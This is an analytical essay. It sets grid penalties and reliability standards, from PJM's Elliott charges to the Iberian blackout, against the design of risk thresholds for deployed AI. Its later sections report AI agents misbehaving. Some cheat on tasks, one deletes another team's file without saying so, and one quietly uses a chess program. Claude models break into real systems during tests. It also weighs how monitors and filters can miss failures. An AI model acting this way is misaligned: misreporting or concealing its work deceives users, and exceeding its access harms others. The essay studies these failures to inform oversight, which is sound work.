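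Fines after blackouts are larger. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million after a 2008 blackout, and California's grid operator, CAISO, agreed to pay $6 million after a 2011 blackout in southern California and Arizona. But CAISO is a non-profit with no shareholders to bear the loss. FERC lets such operators ask to recover a fine from the companies that use their markets, so electricity customers may pay for a failure that harmed them. A fine probably deters a non-profit operator mainly through bad publicity and damage to its managers' careers.

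### Charges that do not depend on fault

A regulator has to establish a violation before imposing a fine, whereas an imbalance charge requires only a meter reading. In Europe, companies that trade wholesale electricity are generally responsible for the cost of departing from their schedules. Suppose a wind farm sells 100 MWh for delivery in one hour but produces only 70. The operator obtains the missing 30 MWh elsewhere and charges the wind farm for it at an imbalance price that reflects grid conditions.

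If power is scarce and the imbalance price is €200, the wind farm pays €6,000 for energy it had sold for €2,400. If the grid has a surplus and the price is €40, the farm pays €1,200 and comes out ahead, because its shortfall helped reduce the surplus. NERC's balancing score treats areas similarly.

Imbalance charges also give companies a reason to forecast well. Suppose each MWh of shortfall costs the wind farm an average of €30, and each MWh of surplus loses it €10 compared with selling in advance. These charges have the same form as the pinball loss described earlier. If *p* is the chance that output falls below the scheduled amount, selling one more MWh adds an expected €30 × *p* in shortfall costs and saves an expected €10 × (1 − *p*) in surplus costs. The added cost equals the saving when *p* is 25%, so the wind farm should sell the 25% quantile of its forecast.

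A wind farm pays for its forecast errors whether they come from carelessness or bad luck, so nobody has to decide whether a particular forecast was reasonable. Over thousands of hours, a company with better forecasts pays less.

Imbalance charges apply to energy that a company has scheduled. A capacity penalty enforces an earlier promise by a plant owner, who is paid to be available in an emergency even if none occurs.

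### PJM's charges after Winter Storm Elliott

PJM's charges for December 2022 were the largest test of such penalties. In each five-minute interval of an emergency, PJM compares a plant's output with the share of its committed capacity that the grid needed. In 2022 it charged a little over $3,000 for each missing MWh. It set this rate by dividing the yearly net cost of a new plant, after subtracting expected market earnings, by 30 hours. It capped a plant's charges for the year at one and a half times that net cost, equal to the charges for 45 hours of complete failure.

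The emergency covered about 23 hours over two days. If PJM had needed 80 MW throughout from a 100 MW plant that produced nothing, the owner would have owed about $5.5 million at $3,000 per MWh. The capacity price in most of PJM's area was $50 per MW per day that year, so the plant would have earned only about $1.8 million for committing its capacity.

PJM assessed more than $1.8 billion in charges in March 2023, according to *PJM Settles Multiple Complaints Concerning $1.8 Billion in Non-Performance Charges*, an account by Wright & Talisman, the law firm that represented PJM. One owner, Lincoln Power, filed for bankruptcy that month. Owners filed 15 complaints with FERC. Some argued that PJM should not have charged them for an emergency during which it was exporting power to its neighbours. Others said PJM had forecast demand too low, which left them too little notice to buy gas before a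 holiday weekend.

PJM pays the money from these charges to plants that supplied more than it required, so reducing the charges would also reduce what those plants' owners receive. Utility Dive reported that Calpine, Invenergy and LS Power were among the companies facing charges, while Constellation, Vistra and Public Service Enterprise Group asked FERC to uphold the charges.

PJM and 80 other parties filed a settlement on 29 September 2023 that cut the charges by 31.7% and released nearly all claims against PJM. PJM admitted no wrongdoing and described the settlement as a purely financial compromise (PJM, 2023). The American Public Power Association put the reduced charges at about $1.25 billion. FERC approved the settlement on 19 December. According to PJM's *Performance Assessment Interval Settlement Implementation* (2024), the cut was the same for every interval and every company except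 those in bankruptcy, and certain parties received further reductions totalling $11.9 million. Utility Dive reported that the settlement left one complaint, from Old Dominion Electric Cooperative, unresolved.

The settlement spared the industry years of litigation, but it cut penalties uniformly, whether an owner had neglected a plant or received late instructions. It also produced no ruling on whether PJM's forecast excused anyone. Owners may now expect reduced penalties after the next disaster, which would weaken the deterrent.

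Separately, in July 2023 FERC approved PJM's narrower definition of the emergencies that trigger charges, which generally requires an actual reserve shortage as well as an emergency instruction. In January 2024, new capacity credits reduced the amount of capacity that many gas plants can promise. The following month, FERC rejected a package that would have based the yearly cap on charges on the auction price instead of the cost of a new plant. At 2022 prices, this would have lowered the cap from roughly $140,000 per MW to about $27,000.

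That rejection kept a strong incentive in place, but PJM had reason to worry about the size of the charges. Penalties work best when a few plants fail and the rest can cover for them. When 46,000 MW fails in the same storm, the total may be more than some owners can pay, and the parties have too much at stake to leave the dispute to a regulator's ruling.

### Britain's 2019 blackout

The British companies paid much less. The two generators and the local network companies paid £10.5 million in total, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's commentary *What happened on August 9th*. That is about £9 for each customer who lost power, although the money went into a redress fund rather than to those customers. Ofgem accepted the payments as voluntary, partly because the companies had cooperated, and made no legal determination of whether they had broken the rules.

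The amount was not trivial compared with the value of the energy lost. Relays cut off 892 MW of demand for up to 45 minutes, so at most about 670 MWh went unserved. At £17,000 per MWh, the value used to set the British planning standard, that energy was worth no more than £11.4 million. This figure leaves out the disruption to rail passengers, which Ofgem considered among the most serious effects.

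Ofgem decided not to penalise the operator, but its findings were critical. Plants and batteries that were supposed to respond within ten seconds delivered 17% less than required, and the operator could not demonstrate a robust way of checking them. The operator had also relied on the Hornsea 1 wind farm to certify its own compliance with the technical rules. The operator's model of how demand affects inertia used eight events from 2016–17, when inertia was higher.

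Ofgem also found that a different fault could have caused a similar blackout that afternoon. Losing both circuits of one line in Yorkshire would have disconnected a group of power stations and then many small generators. The total loss would have been at least 1,600 MW, far more than the operator's reserve could cover. The operator did not believe the security standard required it to cover the loss of the small generators, and sometimes did not do so when it considered the risk low or the cost too high.

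Whether this broke the standard therefore depended on interpretation, and Ofgem never decided. According to Ofgem's *Investigation into 9 August 2019 power outage*, the regulator kept that part of the investigation open after January 2020, then closed it on "administrative priority grounds" because the standard was about to change. Since 2021 the operator has had to write a policy stating which losses it will cover and what that costs, and submit it for Ofgem's approval. This requirement may protect customers better than a fine for breaking an unclear rule would have.

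Small generators were the largest gap in accountability. Between 1,300 and 1,500 MW of their capacity stopped supplying, possibly more than was lost from the large plants. Ofgem suspected that some had never changed their protection settings, although the rules had required it for years. But most did not need a licence, so Ofgem could not fine them for breaching one.

### The Iberian blackout

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal has produced many more cases, but regulators have yet to settle who was responsible. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found no single cause. Equipment can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that affects voltage but delivers no useful energy. The panel found several reasons why this protection failed in Spain:

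- The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, connected its shunt reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) by hand. About 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.
- Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, against 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators disconnected.
- Wind and solar farms ran in a fixed mode that did not respond to changes in voltage.
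- Some conventional plants did not follow the rule on absorbing reactive power. The rule required them to match a reference value only 75% of the time, did not specify how they should respond to rapid changes and had no financial penalty.
- Many generators had protection settings that differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs.

Three groups of generators totalling about 2,000 MW disconnected within 20 seconds, and the collapse followed almost immediately.

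Red Eléctrica blamed power stations for failing to control voltage or disconnecting too early. The companies replied that the operator had scheduled too few conventional plants. At a parliamentary inquiry, one member said that Iberdrola and others had warned the operator about abnormal voltages in the preceding days and that morning, according to the record of the Congreso de los Diputados, Spain's lower house. A witness at another hearing presented data showing that disconnections had increased 4.5-fold between 2021 and 2023 (Congreso de los Diputados). These warnings strengthen the case that Red Eléctrica should have acted sooner. But if generators' protection settings caused some of the disconnections, the generators' owners also had years to correct those settings.

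The CNMC, Spain's energy regulator, opened its first cases on 17 April 2026, including one against Red Eléctrica and 19 against power plants, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). A week later, CNMC (2026) said that the cases did not in themselves attribute the blackout to the companies, and that some concerned conduct on other days. Diari Catalunya's *Nuclear Power Plants Under Scrutiny After Blackout and CNMC Investigations* reported 56 cases. Three alleged very serious offences, one against Red Eléctrica and two against companies that run nuclear plants. The nuclear industry's association said its members' cases were unrelated to the blackout.

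Possible fines totalled €558 million in June, according to Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026). The first fines the regulator, the CNMC, has prepared are for minor offences, with a maximum of €600,000, Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reported on 3 December. The CNMC expects to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and is leaving that of the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, until last (Qué!, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico*, 2026). Cases may take up to 18 months, depending on the seriousness of the offence, so a decision on Red Eléctrica could come as late as October 2027.

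The CNMC cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for 2025 by 84%, partly because of errors in the operator's forecasts and partly because it had sharply increased the use of gas plants to stabilise the grid, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). Red Eléctrica has thus lost income for running too many conventional plants after the blackout, while facing criticism for running too few before it. Both criticisms may be fair, but an operator needs to know how much extra cost the regulator will accept for extra safety.

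The Spanish government also has duties. In October 2026 the European Commission opened a case against Spain for failing to update its blackout response plan (RTVE's *Bruselas abre expediente a España por no actualizar su plan de respuesta* (2026)). The update was due in January.

### When a whole region falls short of its target

In all these cases, a company had accepted a specific duty. When a region fails its planning standard, there may be no such company. In its December 2025 auction for the year beginning in June 2027, PJM bought about 6,600 MW less capacity than its reliability target required. PJM had followed its auction rules, and no plant owner had promised the missing capacity. Federal law did not oblige the states to provide it either, so no one had breached a duty.

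Australia comes closer to making someone responsible because its law turns a region's forecast shortage into a separate duty for each supplier to sign contracts. A supplier that fails to do so can face penalties. The forecast may still be wrong, in which case suppliers pay for contracts nobody needed, or customers lose power even though no supplier broke a rule.

Texas courts have largely closed off another route, suing ERCOT. In June 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled five to four that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which prevents people from suing a government without its consent. ERCOT is a private non-profit corporation, but the majority reasoned that it performs a public function under the state's close control. The dissenting judges objected to giving a private company a government's immunity. The court also held that such complaints belong before the state's utility commission.

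The ruling covered two lawsuits. San Antonio's city-owned utility had sued over ERCOT's handling of payments after the 2021 storm. The other plaintiff, Panda Power, said it had spent about $2.2 billion on new plants because ERCOT's 2011 and 2012 reports predicted serious shortages of generating capacity. The shortages did not appear, and Panda accused ERCOT of deliberately misleading investors. Because of the immunity ruling, no court decided whether that was true.

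Customers had little more success against power station owners. In December 2023 a Texas appeals court ruled that wholesale generators had no legal duty to keep households supplied during the storm, because they sell to the market rather than to households.

Immunity did not keep officials in their jobs after the 2021 storm. ERCOT's board dismissed its chief executive, several directors resigned and all three utility commissioners left. The legislature then changed how the state chooses ERCOT's board. This kind of political accountability can be quick, but it depends on public anger and does not compensate anyone. A reasonable argument for immunity is that damages for a statewide outage could bankrupt an operator the state cannot do without, and customers would have to fund its replacement. The argument is weaker for deliberate deception, which Panda alleged.

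### Blaming a forecaster for one bad outcome

Even without immunity, it would be hard to prove that a probabilistic forecast was negligent. Suppose an operator's reserve should be enough in 99% of hours, and one evening it runs out. With a sound forecast the chance of this was 1%, and with a bad one it might have been 4%. If 90% of such forecasts are sound, the evidence raises the probability that this one was bad from 10% to only about 31%:

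(0.1 × 0.04) ÷ (0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.31

If a regulator punished the operator after every such evening, about two in three punishments would be wrong. The operator would also start holding too much reserve, because customers pay for reserve while the operator takes the blame for a shortage.

Regulators can instead judge a forecaster on a long record, as happens automatically with imbalance charges. The Spanish incentive is closer to this because it covers a year's performance. For rare events there is no long record, so a regulator has to examine how the operator made the forecast. The regulator can check whether the operator followed the approved method, used the available data, tested earlier forecasts and acted on warnings. Ofgem could criticise a model based on eight old events without having to show that a better one would have prevented the blackout.

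Such a review has its own weakness, since an operator can follow an approved method that is wrong. Before the 2021 storm, for example, no rule required ERCOT to include low wind in its extreme case. In such cases, those who wrote or approved the method are partly responsible, but they are rarely subject to penalties.

### Strict penalties and hidden errors

Penalties can also encourage companies to hide mistakes. Montpelier Generating Station, a plant in PJM's area, reported breakdowns during Winter Storm Elliott as maintenance, which excused it from the emergency charges. FERC made the plant and its parent company repay $674,064 and fined them $105,000, according to Certrec's *FERC Assessed a Civil Penalty of $105,000*.

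That fine looks too small to deter anyone. If the repayment equalled what the plant had gained, a company interested only in money would expect to profit from the same scheme unless its chance of being caught was at least 87% (674,064 ÷ 779,064). FERC can impose much larger penalties. In April 2026 it ordered American Efficient, which sold energy savings as capacity, to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million plus interest for manipulating the PJM and MISO markets, according to FERC's list of cases.

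Higher fines give companies a stronger reason to avoid violations, but they may not persuade anyone to report one. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of being caught and fined *F*. Its expected cost of staying silent is 0.3*F*, so reporting the violation is cheaper only if doing so cuts the fine by more than 70%. Doubling the fine doubles both costs and leaves the choice unchanged. To encourage reporting, a regulator has to offer a larger discount or detect more violations. When FERC revised its penalty guidelines in 2010, it separated the credit for self-reporting from the credits for cooperating, accepting responsibility and avoiding a hearing. A company can therefore benefit from reporting a violation even if it later contests the case.

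Investigators can also keep the search for causes separate from decisions about punishment. ENTSO-E's expert panel had no power to assign liability, which should have made companies more willing to explain what went wrong. But the separation was incomplete. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists three officials from the regulator, CNMC, among the panel's 49 members, along with an expert from Red Eléctrica. The regulator told parliament that its work on the panel had complemented its own investigations (Congreso de los Diputados). Engineers who know this may be more guarded next time, although a regulator without access to the technical evidence would be more likely to punish the wrong company.

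Leniency also has drawbacks. Before the British blackout on 9 August, simulations by the owner of the Hornsea 1 wind farm and its equipment manufacturer had shown voltage control problems at the farm's full planned output. The owner planned a software update for 13 August but did not discuss the problems with the grid operator. It installed the update the day after the blackout. The owner had not expected trouble at the lower output the farm had reached by 9 August, so its silence may have been an honest misjudgement. A firm duty to disclose such results, with a substantial penalty for withholding them and little or none for the fault itself, would have given the operator a chance to limit the farm's output until the owner installed the update.

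## Which practices could inform risk thresholds for deployed AI systems

AI developers also have to set limits on risks they can forecast only roughly. An AI risk threshold is a stated level of risk or capability at which a developer must add safeguards, pause or not deploy. As of December 2026, most thresholds describe what a model can do, and neither the EU's code of practice nor the main American state laws appear to set a maximum probability of harm. Grid practice is most useful for AI failures common enough to count. For catastrophes, grid operators' methods of preparing for a failure are more useful than their methods of estimating its probability.

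### What the existing thresholds require

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers promised to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Developers have since published frameworks that list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each one triggers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes these thresholds as largely qualitative. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern, but it contains no number that a regulator could enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for quantifying its risk tolerance, because the developer's framework referred only to capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks".

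The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the most advanced general-purpose models, which it identifies mainly by the computing power used in training. Developers can meet these duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits them to specifying which risks they will accept, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and deciding on that basis whether to proceed with a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria must be measurable, based on capabilities and fixed in advance. Each developer chooses its own level of acceptable risk but cannot relax it just before a release.

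California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

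SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its only requirement for likelihood is that the risk be "foreseeable and material". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the law as requiring measurable thresholds, but each developer writes its own.

The closest grid equivalent is BAL-502, which requires American planners to study their reserve margin but doesn't require anyone to obtain the capacity. SB 53 is somewhat stronger because developers must follow the frameworks they publish, but they can also rewrite those frameworks. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Claude developer Anthropic, objected that the company's latest framework drops unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic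 Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

### The case for a numerical limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for stating directly how much risk is too much. For example, a company could set a maximum increase, in percentage points, in the likelihood that cybercriminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage. This limit addresses harm itself instead of a proxy, and lets the company compare different dangers in the same units. A company that commits to a number in advance also finds it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

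Other industries set numerical limits on risk. American aviation guidance allows at most one failure per billion flight-hours that would prevent safe flight and landing. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to an annual risk of death above one in 10,000.

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. There are few past incidents from which to estimate AI risks, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low estimate. They recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Risk estimates would also "inform" decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, for example, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

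A grid planner similarly converts a limit of 0.1 shortfall days a year into a number of megawatts that an auditor can check. Koessler and colleagues reviewed industries including aviation, nuclear power, space launches and shipping, but did not list electricity grids. The comparisons with grid practice here are inferences unless a source is named.

Later work has not supplied the missing numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes Bayesian networks, which divide a threat into linked factors and update their probabilities as evidence arrives. Australia's grid operator, AEMO, used such a network for its reserve alarms until 2024. AEMO could train its network on a steady supply of forecast errors, but a network for rare cyberattacks would depend much more on expert judgement.

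*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a problem with the usual practice of calculating risk as probability times severity. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear infinite, and so would the risk, so the model would fail any risk threshold. A limit on probability alone avoids this problem, but someone still has to choose the limit.

### Conditions that make grid limits work

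Grid limits depend on conditions that are only partly present for AI:

| Condition | On the grid | Common AI failures | AI catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable events | Hundreds of thousands of minutes of frequency data a year | Runs in which an agent cheats | Too few to count |
| A stable process | Plants and weather patterns change over years | Models change within months | Models change, and attackers adapt |
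| A shared measurement | Frequency and metered flows | Benchmarks with different definitions | None |
| A price on failure | Imbalance prices, value of lost load | Cost of repairing or redoing the work | No agreed figure |
| A fallback | Reserve, then load shedding | Human review or an older model | Withdrawal, if it comes early enough |

Cheating by AI agents comes closest to meeting these conditions. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. For the cheating benchmark, the tracker lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file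 that another team was still using and did not report it.

The cheating rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It takes few runs to establish a difference that large. If a model cheats in 8 of 1,000 independent runs, its true rate is probably between 0.35% and 1.6%. If it cheats in 80, the range is about 6.4% to 9.9%. But a thousand runs would not reliably separate GPT-6.2 Astra from GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 1.1%.

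An average can also hide a concentrated problem, as it does for power shortages. A model that averages 0.8% over 25 scenarios might cheat in 20% of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that scenario would learn little from the average.

### How many trials a low rate requires

The rarer a failure is, the more trials a developer needs to show that it is rare. If trials are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, this chance falls to 5% after 29,956 trials, so a developer that sees no failure in about 30,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. For small *p*, the number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ *p*.

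| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 1,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | One month |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 8 years |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 8,200 years |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 to about 47,000, and two failures raise it to about 63,000. Even that rate may be too high for a widely used product, because at 10 million tasks a day it would mean 1,000 failures a day.

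Unlike grid operators, who cannot observe a hundred winters at once, AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model in parallel and, if they can afford it, complete 3 million trials in weeks. But repeating the same test adds little information. Suppose a developer runs 25 scenarios 1,200 times each, for 30,000 runs in total, and the model either always fails a given scenario or never does. The developer then has only 25 independent trials, and if the model passes them all, the developer can rule out only failure rates above about 11%.

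The number of clean trials needed rises further if the monitor misses failures. If it catches 80% of them, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 37,000 clean trials instead of 30,000. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to count cheating and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The American standards agency NIST similarly describes its counts as what its tool detected, not as an absolute measure of any model's behaviour.

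Aircraft makers calculate a rate of one in a billion from component failure rates and the ways those failures can combine, rather than demonstrating it by flying billions of hours. An AI developer can measure some components, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but has no comparable list of components for the model itself.

### A performance limit for common failures

AI rules could separate planning standards from performance limits, as grid rules do. A regulator or a large customer could limit the share of real tasks in which an agent cheats, as measured in a sample of its work, and let the developer choose how to meet that limit. Estimates of catastrophic risk would remain a planning matter, with a duty to produce and explain them.

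NERC combines a yearly balancing score with a limit on how long a serious imbalance may last. A risk threshold for an AI system might similarly combine a monthly average with a duty to act immediately after any severe incident. Without that duty, a developer could offset a few very harmful runs with many harmless ones.

The larger difficulty is agreeing on what to count. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) describes asking OpenAI's Astra to demonstrate "your ability" at chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of the model's own ability as what it could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning, the model did not use the program in any of five further attempts. Five attempts are very few, but the contrast is too large to be due to chance.

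Hoang's result with the first prompt may reflect a misunderstanding instead of dishonesty, in which case clearer instructions would prevent much apparent cheating. But the model also failed to mention the program, and users will often give instructions as loose as that prompt. A performance limit would need a published definition that covers both the conduct and whether the model discloses it, just as NERC specifies how areas must calculate their imbalance and how accurate their frequency meters must be.

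Developers could also pay for common failures without proof of fault, as wind farms pay for imbalances. A contract might require a refund plus a fixed charge for every task in which an agent falsified its results. This would reward developers of reliable models and give customers a reason to check the work. It would fail if only the developer could detect the falsification, because the developer would lose money by reporting it.

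A low cheating rate would still be weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the claim in its title, which is plausible as a warning sign, but it doesn't follow that a model that rarely cheats has no larger problems. Similarly, the 2021 emergency would have barely changed Texas's frequency score, because rare disasters hardly affect an average.

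### The missing denominator

Records of serious AI incidents are hard to turn into rates. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents and classes 121 as severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. These reports can help identify which kinds of failure to test for, but they can't be used to measure whether agents are becoming safer.

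Even a developer with complete logs has to decide what counts as a trial. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases in about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access. It found the fourth in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

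Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Both rates are calculated correctly, but they differ by a factor of about 2,500. The smaller set is more relevant to the risk of break-ins during cyber tests, since most of the larger set gave the models no opportunity to break in. Grid operators avoid much of this ambiguity because they count every hour once. An AI limit would have to specify the kind of task and the access the model had, or a developer could lower its reported rate by counting more harmless conversations.

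All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weak evidence about how often models would break into systems under other conditions. Similarly, ten power plants that freeze in one storm are not ten independent tests of how often plants fail.

### A fixed minimum beneath the estimate

European grid operators must hold enough reserve to cover the largest single loss, even when they estimate that a smaller reserve would be enough 99% of the time. This protects customers if the estimate is wrong.

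An AI rule could combine a risk estimate with a capability threshold in the same way. For example, once a model could give serious help with a biological weapon, certain safeguards would be compulsory however unlikely the developer thought an attack was, and a high risk estimate could add more. Koessler and colleagues would allow more flexibility, because a threshold that ignores likelihood may be too restrictive. But they also note the incentive to produce low estimates, which is a good reason to let estimates tighten the requirement more easily than they loosen it.

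A grid operator knows how many megawatts it would lose if its largest unit failed, but nobody knows the largest harm an AI model could cause. The minimum therefore has to come from a list of specific failures. One possibility is an N-1 rule for safeguards, under which the risk must remain acceptable if any one safeguard fails. Koessler and colleagues mention redundancy and layered defences among the principles that should guide capability thresholds, though they do not propose this rule.

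According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier that screens for dangerous content. It then revised its assessment of some chemical and biological risks for the earlier period. Under an N-1 rule, Anthropic would have had to show beforehand that its other defences could cope with such a gap.

An N-1 rule for AI safeguards works only if the remaining safeguards do not share the fault that disabled the first. Suppose three filters each miss 5% of attacks. If they fail independently, all three miss one attack in 8,000. If 1% of attacks use a technique that defeats every filter, all three miss at least one in 100. Filters built on the same underlying model might well share such a weakness, just as gas plants on one pipeline can all lose fuel in cold weather. The N-1 list of single failures would need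 to include the loss of all three filters from a shared cause.

### Choosing the level and reviewing it

Under the EU code, developers choose their own level of acceptable risk, whereas for Australia's reliability standard, a mixed panel consults the public and a separate commission decides. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds, because the decision concerns how much danger the public should bear.

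A mixed panel would be easiest to set up for common failures, because its members could estimate what those failures cost. If each cheating run costs a customer £50 to detect and repair, and a stricter safeguard adds £0.20 to every run, the safeguard is worth buying when it prevents cheating in more than 0.4% of runs. Grid operators make the same comparison using the value of lost load, with similar doubts about whose losses to count.

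Catastrophes have no comparable price. Koessler and colleagues report that the permitted yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries, so copying another industry's limit does not settle what the limit for AI should be. They describe one systematic attempt, in which shipping regulators derived an acceptable ratio of risk to benefit from aviation and used company revenue to measure the benefit. They note that for AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of scientific advances. A panel could not calculate an acceptable level of risk, but it could still negotiate one and publish its assumptions.

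Reviews would have to be more frequent than for power stations. AEMO must reconsider its alarm level at least once a year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering February to July, includes updates to two of the company's thresholds, for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast. But when the same company revises a threshold, assesses its models against it and decides whether to release them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change corrected a mistake or just suited the company. A panel could approve changes before the assessment begins.

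Many developers measure marginal risk, the increase in risk over a baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that their baselines vary, with some comparing a model to human performance. Koessler and colleagues warn that including competitors' expected models in the baseline could let each company justify reckless behaviour by pointing to the others.

Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each new model is allowed to add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, ten releases could add one percentage point without any developer exceeding its limit. NERC avoids this by dividing one frequency target among all the areas of a grid. An AI regulator would need to cap the total added risk and divide it among developers, which would be much harder without a way to measure each developer's contribution.

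### Graded alarms and a way to retreat

AEMO's three alarm levels are more gradual than the single cutoff used in many AI thresholds, and only the higher two can lead to intervention. Koessler and colleagues make a similar suggestion based on other industries, which often set two risk levels. Risk above the higher level is unacceptable, and companies must reduce risk above the lower level as far as is reasonably practicable.

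For a deployed agent, a rise in cheating might first trigger more checking of its work. A larger rise could require human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and a severe incident could lead to the agent's withdrawal. Less disruptive responses can have low thresholds, because a false alarm wastes only some staff time. Withdrawal would need stronger evidence or much greater potential harm.

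Anthropic already has an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models and developers' claims about them, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed this threshold. Both findings can be true, because an early warning does not mean that catastrophe is likely, just as a low-level reserve alarm does not mean that customers will lose power. But an early warning is of little use if the developer and an outside reviewer cannot agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold.

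The threshold also has to leave enough time to respond. AEMO works backwards from how long its emergency reserves need to start. Similarly, if a new safeguard takes six months to build, the threshold has to be a capability level that models reach at least six months before they gain the dangerous capability. Developers seldom know in advance how quickly models will gain it, which is a reason to build the safeguard before anyone needs it.

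Load shedding gives grid operators a last resort they can use within minutes. A developer that runs a model on its own computers has a similar option, since it can restrict the model or return customers to an older version. If anyone can download the model's files, the developer cannot recall the copies, so nearly all the protection has to come from the decision whether to release the model. A graded alarm after release can do little more than warn people.

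### What METR's reviews could check

California's market monitor could recalculate the grid operator's reserve requirements and compare them with thousands of later forecast errors, but an outside reviewer of catastrophic AI risk has much less evidence for such a check.

Anthropic's August report concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this conclusion for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have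 detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from public evidence.

The reviewers usefully distinguish between a correct conclusion and a reliable method. A winter without power cuts does not show that a grid operator's forecast was sound, and the absence of a catastrophe would likewise be weak support for Anthropic's method. The reviewers' agreement also rests on the models' limited ability, so it will hold only for a limited time, because that protection weakens as models improve.

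Anthropic expresses many of its judgements in words. In its report, it calls hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", based on supporting claims it rates as unlikely or somewhat unlikely. One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.5%, and no later evidence could show who was right. With numbers, readers could at least see that they disagreed, although nobody could test a single probability for a catastrophe.

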